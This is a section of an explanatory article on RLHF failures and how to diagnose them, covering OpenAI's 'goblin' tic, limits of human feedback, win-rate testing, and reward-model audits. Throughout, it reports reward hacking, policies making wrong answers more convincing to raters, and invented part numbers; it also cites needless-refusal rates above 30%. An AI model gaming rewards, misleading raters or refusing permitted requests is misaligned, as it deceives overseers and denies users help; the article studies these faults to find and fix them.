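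OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of those answers contained the creature words, the words became more common in the model's outputs, and developers used some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

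OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Two thirds of the mentions had come from responses written under the Nerdy instructions, so the drop doesn't show that the model itself had changed. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions. The instruction limited them in Codex, but the model's weights still encoded the tendency to produce them.

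The evidence for the reward's role is strong, because the comparison held the task fixed and the preference appeared in most datasets. But OpenAI doesn't report training the model with and without the reused data, so we can't tell from its account how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from that data.

The goblin case shows that a fault can spread beyond the setting in which developers reward it, and that a new model can inherit it while they are still looking for the cause. Developers could spot the goblins easily because the word is rare and simple to count. A slight increase in flattery or false confidence could spread the same way and be much harder to find.

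### When the feedback itself is the limit

Better training can't recover information that people's judgements don't contain. Two theoretical papers from 2025 use this idea to propose a limit on what RLHF can achieve, but both results depend heavily on their assumptions.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is unreliable on a share α of prompts. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answers to those prompts are right. Raters' choices on them lean away from an even split by ε, and on all other prompts raters choose at random. If getting the difficult prompts wrong costs γ in average value, any method that uses n comparisons must, in the worse of the two worlds, lose at least

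(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

This minimum loss shrinks quickly as labels are added, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With α at 1% and ε at 0.05, it is about 9% of γ after 5,000 comparisons and about 0.001% after 50,000. Gaikwad also proves that a flag marking the difficult prompts would solve the problem, because a developer could collect labels on those prompts and follow the majority.

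There is a gap between this proof and the paper's description of the feedback. Suppose users ask whether two drugs are safe to take together. In world 1 the right answer is "safe", and raters choose it 55% of the time. In world 2 the right answer is "not safe", and raters choose it 45% of the time. Raters therefore pick "safe" 55% of the time in both worlds, so the labels look identical.

That matches the paper's definition, under which raters lean towards the truth in one world and away from it in the other. No number of labels could then distinguish the two worlds, so every method would lose at least γ/2 in one of them. The flag wouldn't help, because it marks the same prompts in both worlds whether or not the raters are right. In the proof, however, the two worlds produce opposite labels. This amounts to assuming that raters favour the right answer in both, so the feedback is weak and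 rare but not misleading.

The case that the proof leaves out is more worrying, and Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can arise in practice. In those experiments, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people with little time to check them. Correcting the raters' mistake takes evidence from outside the labels, such as a drug database, the results of acting on the advice, or specialists who don't share the mistake. A flag would also be enough if it showed which way the raters were wrong, since a developer could then reverse their labels.

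Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person giving feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity. Suppose there are M equally likely things that a user might want, and the feedback carries at most C bits of information about which it is. For a task where each answer is simply right or wrong, the error rate is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

One choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, so with 1,024 possibilities the error rate is at least 80%. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring the error rate below this limit, because the formula doesn't include the size of the training set.

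But the formula describes a learner that gets one piece of feedback about each new target. If people give k independent labels about the same target, the feedback can carry up to k bits, and the minimum falls to 1 − (k + 1)/10, reaching zero at nine labels. Real labels carry less than 1 bit each. A rater who is right 84% of the time, as in the earlier estimate for InstructGPT, supplies about 0.37 bits per label, so the minimum reaches zero after about 25 labels.

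The limit therefore applies poorly to standards that many users share, such as writing clearly for a six-year-old, because thousands of labels can bear on the same standard. It matters more for personal wishes that change with each request. Even there, the proof assumes that the prompt reveals nothing about what the user wants, but most prompts reveal a lot. A clarifying question, a written complaint, or a memory of what the same user wanted before can supply more information.

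*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks more optimistic but concerns a different question. It bounds how far a policy trained on only n prompts falls short of the best possible one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many prompts halve it. For one standard training method, unfinished training adds a term that shrinks with the number of steps T as T^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

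This is consistent with the limits on feedback, because Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every answer. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the features seen in training come to cover those in new prompts. The bound therefore measures the error from training the policy on a limited sample of prompts. The same mathematics applies if the reward includes a bonus for length, but the policy then approaches the best one for a reward that favours long answers.

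## Testing the new model and tracing a fault

Before releasing a new policy, a developer has to test whether it is better than the old one. If it isn't, the developer has to work out which stage went wrong, because faults in the prompts, the labels, the reward model and the training run can all produce the same symptom.

### Tests before release

The easiest test is the reward model win rate. Both policies answer the same prompts, and the win rate is how often the reward model scores the new policy's answer higher. Training has already pushed the new policy towards answers that this reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly, so some of the reward model's errors show up as improvement. Using new prompts doesn't solve this, because a feature that earns an undeserved high score on one prompt often does so on others.

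The scores from Han and colleagues' heart model had tracked live reactions closely, but they still advise using it to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also recommends independent tests, and suggests looking for answers that earn unusually high reward but do poorly on other checks.

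Fresh human comparisons are more independent, but rater errors make them hard to interpret. Before CharacterFlywheel's launch, each new version won 53.6–57.6% of comparisons when judged by reward models, but only 50.2–52.5% when judged by people. Noise could explain much of that difference. If raters pick the wrong answer 35% of the time, a true win rate of 57.6% would be measured as about 52.3%, so a gap like this doesn't by itself show overoptimisation.

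Targeted tests measure one behaviour at a time. Nie and colleagues count needless refusals, lecturing, broken character instructions and unformatted blocks of text, some with programs and others with AI judges. Needless refusals rose above 30% on internal traffic in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% in later versions. Such tests find only the faults somebody thought to look for, and OpenAI used no sycophancy test when it approved the GPT-4o update.

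If an AI judge runs the tests, the judge needs testing too. *BiasScope* (2026) automates part of this. It alters answers in ways known to mislead judges and collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes. Another model uses those explanations to suggest further biases, which *BiasScope* then checks.

Experts who use the model freely can notice faults that no test covers. However, there are usually few such experts, and a developer may find it hard to weigh their impressions against a favourable test score.

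Live A/B tests are the only tests in which people use the model for their own purposes. They miss harms that users enjoy or don't notice, and a one-week test gives little evidence about what happens after a month. They also expose real people to any problems the earlier tests missed.

### How many comparisons

For a win rate p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of comparisons needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

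Near 50%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 comparisons, two points about 2,400, and one point about 9,600.

If the new model's true win rate is 55%, a test with 385 comparisons has only about an even chance of distinguishing it from 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons. CharacterFlywheel's smallest pre-launch lead was 0.2 points, a win rate of 50.2%, and it would take 240,000 comparisons just to bring the margin of error down to the size of that lead.

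Published margins also need checking. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 805 prompts and reported one win rate as 55.1% ± 1.7. The 1.7 is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points.

Very small tests can reverse a ranking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide to failures in training with program-checked rewards, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. With 36 examples, a result near 50% has a margin of error of 16 points.

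The formula assumes independent comparisons. Ten turns from one conversation share a user, a topic and a character, so they provide less information than ten turns from separate conversations. A developer can also estimate the win rate well and still miss rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 gives dangerous advice, 385 replies from the new policy have only a 32% chance of including one. The developer would need about 3,000 ordinary prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, so it is better to write prompts that provoke it.

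### CharacterFlywheel's version 12

Version 12 had a reward model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On internal traffic, which comes from staff and vendors who test the characters, it was 43.7%. In the live test, engagement breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic that the reward model's training data came from. They do not make clear whether one reward model scored both kinds of traffic or each had its own. The jump in emoji use is a poor explanation by itself, because it began in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

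Because of this failure, the team made a rule that the reward model win rate must stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%. The team also treats a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement rose again.

This is weak evidence for the exact numbers. One failure at 70.7% can't show whether failures start at 66% or 70%. The three later successes add little, because seven of the eight post-launch versions raised depth. At that rate, three versions in a row would all succeed 67% of the time even without a rule. The new guidelines and data mix that reduced emoji use may also have helped.

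The rule limits each step but not the total distance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Five such steps add up to 2.03, so the same reward model would score the fifth version above the starting one 88% of the time. Retraining the reward model between versions makes this less dangerous, but the rule doesn't require it.

A high win rate can also be deserved, since fixing badly broken formatting might improve 70% of replies. Treating 65% as the point at which people must compare the two versions therefore seems more sensible than treating it as a pass mark. Nie and colleagues describe side-by-side human comparisons only for the period before launch, so version 12 may have reached users without one. The 43.7% was probably the more useful warning, because it meant that even the reward model more often scored the old version higher on that traffic,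 and seeing this didn't depend on a finely set threshold.

### Finding the stage at fault

To trace a fault, a developer changes one thing at a time and keeps the prompts, sampling settings and test the same.

1. **Repeat the test.** Verma's first checks for a result that won't reproduce are the sample size, the sampling settings and the code that extracts answers.
2. **Find out when the fault appeared.** Run the same test on the starting model and on checkpoints from each training stage. If the fault is just as common after supervised fine-tuning, this round's reinforcement learning didn't cause it, and the fine-tuning data is the place to look.
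3. **Label fresh pairs from the new policy.** Compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on old held-out pairs, using several raters per pair. If accuracy has dropped but raters agree with each other as often as before, the reward model is probably stale. If agreement has dropped too, the new pairs may simply be closer calls.
4. **Have experts re-judge disputed labels.** They should not see the original labels, and should also judge a random sample of undisputed pairs. If they side with the raters against the reward model, the reward model is wrong. If they side with the reward model, the raters probably slipped. If they reject labels on which the raters and the reward model agree, the guidelines or a shared bias are the likely cause.
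5. **Train with less optimisation.** Try an earlier checkpoint or a larger β with the same reward model. If quality improves, the run went too far. If the fault shows up after very little training, the reward probably favours it directly.
6. **Test unseen kinds of prompt.** If the fault occurs only on topics missing from training, the prompt sets need widening. If it is as common on familiar topics, more varied prompts alone are unlikely to cure it.

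Steps 1 and 2 need few new labels, and step 5 takes little extra work if the team has saved its checkpoints, so these three steps are worth doing before hiring experts.

With an answer key, the comparison in step 3 can run throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares the reward with the truth on all 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, which is good evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward. In 57% of the logged groups of eight, every answer was right or every answer was wrong, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from them. This is why a better reward had only partly led to a better policy, and the remedy is to choose different prompts. Chat has no answer key, so raters have to judge the answers, and a developer can check only a sample.

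### Replacing one stage with a better one

Another way to find a weak stage is to swap in a nearly perfect version of it and see whether the fault disappears. In an early example, Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a simulator for testing RLHF methods cheaply, to train policies on labels from three sources: people, a pool of 13 simulated raters with 25% of their labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. They measured each source's inconsistency by how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rates were 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

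With the human and noisy simulated labels, more optimisation raised the policies' win rates up to a point and then lowered them. The decline didn't appear with the consistent GPT-4 labels. Dubois and colleagues suggested that variable labels had degraded the reward model and made overoptimisation worse.

That comparison changed two things at once, however, because GPT-4 also judged the policies trained on its labels. Any taste that the labels passed on would have looked like quality in the test. Human judges gave a more independent result:

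| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate in human comparisons |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated raters | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Consistent simulated labels were better than noisy ones. Human labels were better still, even though people disagreed with each other far more than GPT-4 did with itself. Using GPT-4's consistent labels removed random errors, but it also replaced people's preferences with GPT-4's. The five-point lead for human labels is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

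A developer can run smaller swaps on a few hundred prompts. In one, people and the reward model each choose the best of the same four completions. If the people's choices are good and the reward model's are poor, the reward model is at fault. If even the people's choices are poor, the policy can't yet write a good answer, and it probably needs better fine-tuning data. The developer can also keep the reward model and replace reinforcement learning with best-of-four sampling, to test whether the training run over-optimized the policy against the reward model.

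### Tools for auditing a reward model

Several recent tools look for unwanted preferences in a reward model before a policy has learned to exploit them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model read scored answers and propose traits that might be earning reward. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove one trait. The method keeps traits that raise the reward but that an AI judge dislikes, then generates variations of them and tests those.

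They applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. On political questions, the model tended to prefer answers with triple spaces between words. On questions about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised an answer's score by an average of 2.52, but the judge chose the version with those details only 16% of the time. Of the 17 candidate biases the method found, ten held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

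Some biases appear only on certain prompts. Turning an answer into a list had almost no effect on the score across a broad mixture of prompts (0.02), but added 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. An audit that averages over all traffic could miss this bias.

OpenAI's ARGO turns a reward model into a readable rubric. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics that make an AI judge agree with the reward model as closely as possible. They compared reward models trained on the preferences of ordinary users and of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The ordinary users' rubric rewarded confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The experts' rubric put more weight on following instructions and avoiding invented facts. The two groups judged different prompts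 and answers, so differences between the people don't fully explain the contrast.

A third reward model, for web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. These rubrics are incomplete summaries. The rubric for ordinary users matched about 76% of the reward model's choices, so the other 24% could reflect preferences that the rubric leaves out.

A developer can audit the preference data separately to tell whether a bias began in the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface features that predict which answer won. In RewardBench 2's section on staying on topic, it found that length and formatting were strongly associated with the rejected answers. If a feature predicts the raters' choices, that suggests the bias began in the labels or the choice of pairs. If the reward model favours the feature but the labels don't, the bias more likely began in reward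 model training.

Audits can also supply material for repairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 scored pairs to find six likely routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on examples built from these routes improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward model's final layer, which produces the score, and raised average results on three benchmarks by 7 to 18 percentage points. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similarly light correction for simple biases, but reports that other biases resist it.

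A repaired reward model still has to be tested in training. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers shorter, as intended. The policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of old answers can distinguish a real repair from one that moves the problem to another trait. None of the 30 published repairs it reviews includes enough evidence to rule out such a shift. It recommends optimising the answers of at least two policies against each repaired reward model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results.

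### An invented case

The company and figures in this example are invented. A chatbot for home repairs has finished its fourth round. The reward model scores the new policy's answers higher on 62% of prompts, and raters prefer them in 57% of 800 comparisons. But two plumbers who try the chatbot for an afternoon notice that it recommends parts that don't exist.

The team writes 500 prompts about replacing a part, then writes a program that looks up each part number in the replies in a catalogue. The old policy invents a part number in 3% of replies and the new one in 14%. The figure was still 3% after supervised fine-tuning, so the increase came during reinforcement learning.

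The obvious cause to check is a stale reward model. Raters label 400 fresh pairs, and the reward model matches 70% of their choices, compared with 71% on old pairs. It still reproduces the raters' judgements about as well as before, so more labels of the same kind won't help.

Tradespeople then re-judge 200 old pairs in which only one answer gives a part number. They check the catalogue and choose that answer 41% of the time, whereas the raters had chosen it 68% of the time. A checkpoint from halfway through training invents numbers in 8% of replies, so stopping early would reduce the harm, but the reward would still favour invented numbers. The policy has also started inventing product names on gardening questions, which were in neither prompt set, so the problem isn't confined to plumbing.

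To confirm the cause, the team has raters relabel the part-number pairs twice, once with the catalogue and once without it. It then trains a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, using the same settings. The policy from the catalogue labels invents part numbers in 4% of replies, compared with 13% for the other, so access to the catalogue, rather than relabelling alone, made the difference. The repaired policy also tells users to call a professional twice as often. Before releasing it, the team asks the tradespeople to check whether those warnings are justified.

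### Symptoms, tests and repairs

A fault can have more than one cause, so the developer should rerun the original test after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely stages | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model win rate rises while human win rate falls | Reward model, policy training | Accuracy on fresh pairs; human comparison of an earlier checkpoint | Fresh labels and retraining; stop earlier |
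| Raters approve but experts object | Guidelines, labels | Experts re-judge old pairs without seeing the labels | Clearer rules, more time or checking tools; relabel affected pairs |
| Reward hardly rises | Prompts, reward model | Spread of scores among completions to each prompt | Choose prompts with more spread; label the policy's own completions |
| One topic or language gets worse | Prompts, reward model | Results by topic; reward model accuracy on that topic | Add prompts and labels for it |
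| A phrase or style spreads | Fine-tuning data, conversation histories, reward model | Count it after each stage; score pairs that differ only in that feature | Clean the text or correct the reward |
| Answers become alike | Policy training, reward model | Similarity of repeated samples at each checkpoint | Return to an earlier checkpoint; correct any reward for one style |
| Offline tests improve but live results don't | Test prompts, raters' idea of quality | Raters compare both policies on recent live prompts | Refresh the test prompts; revise the guidelines |
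| The result changes when repeated | The test itself | Same settings with more prompts | A larger, fixed test |
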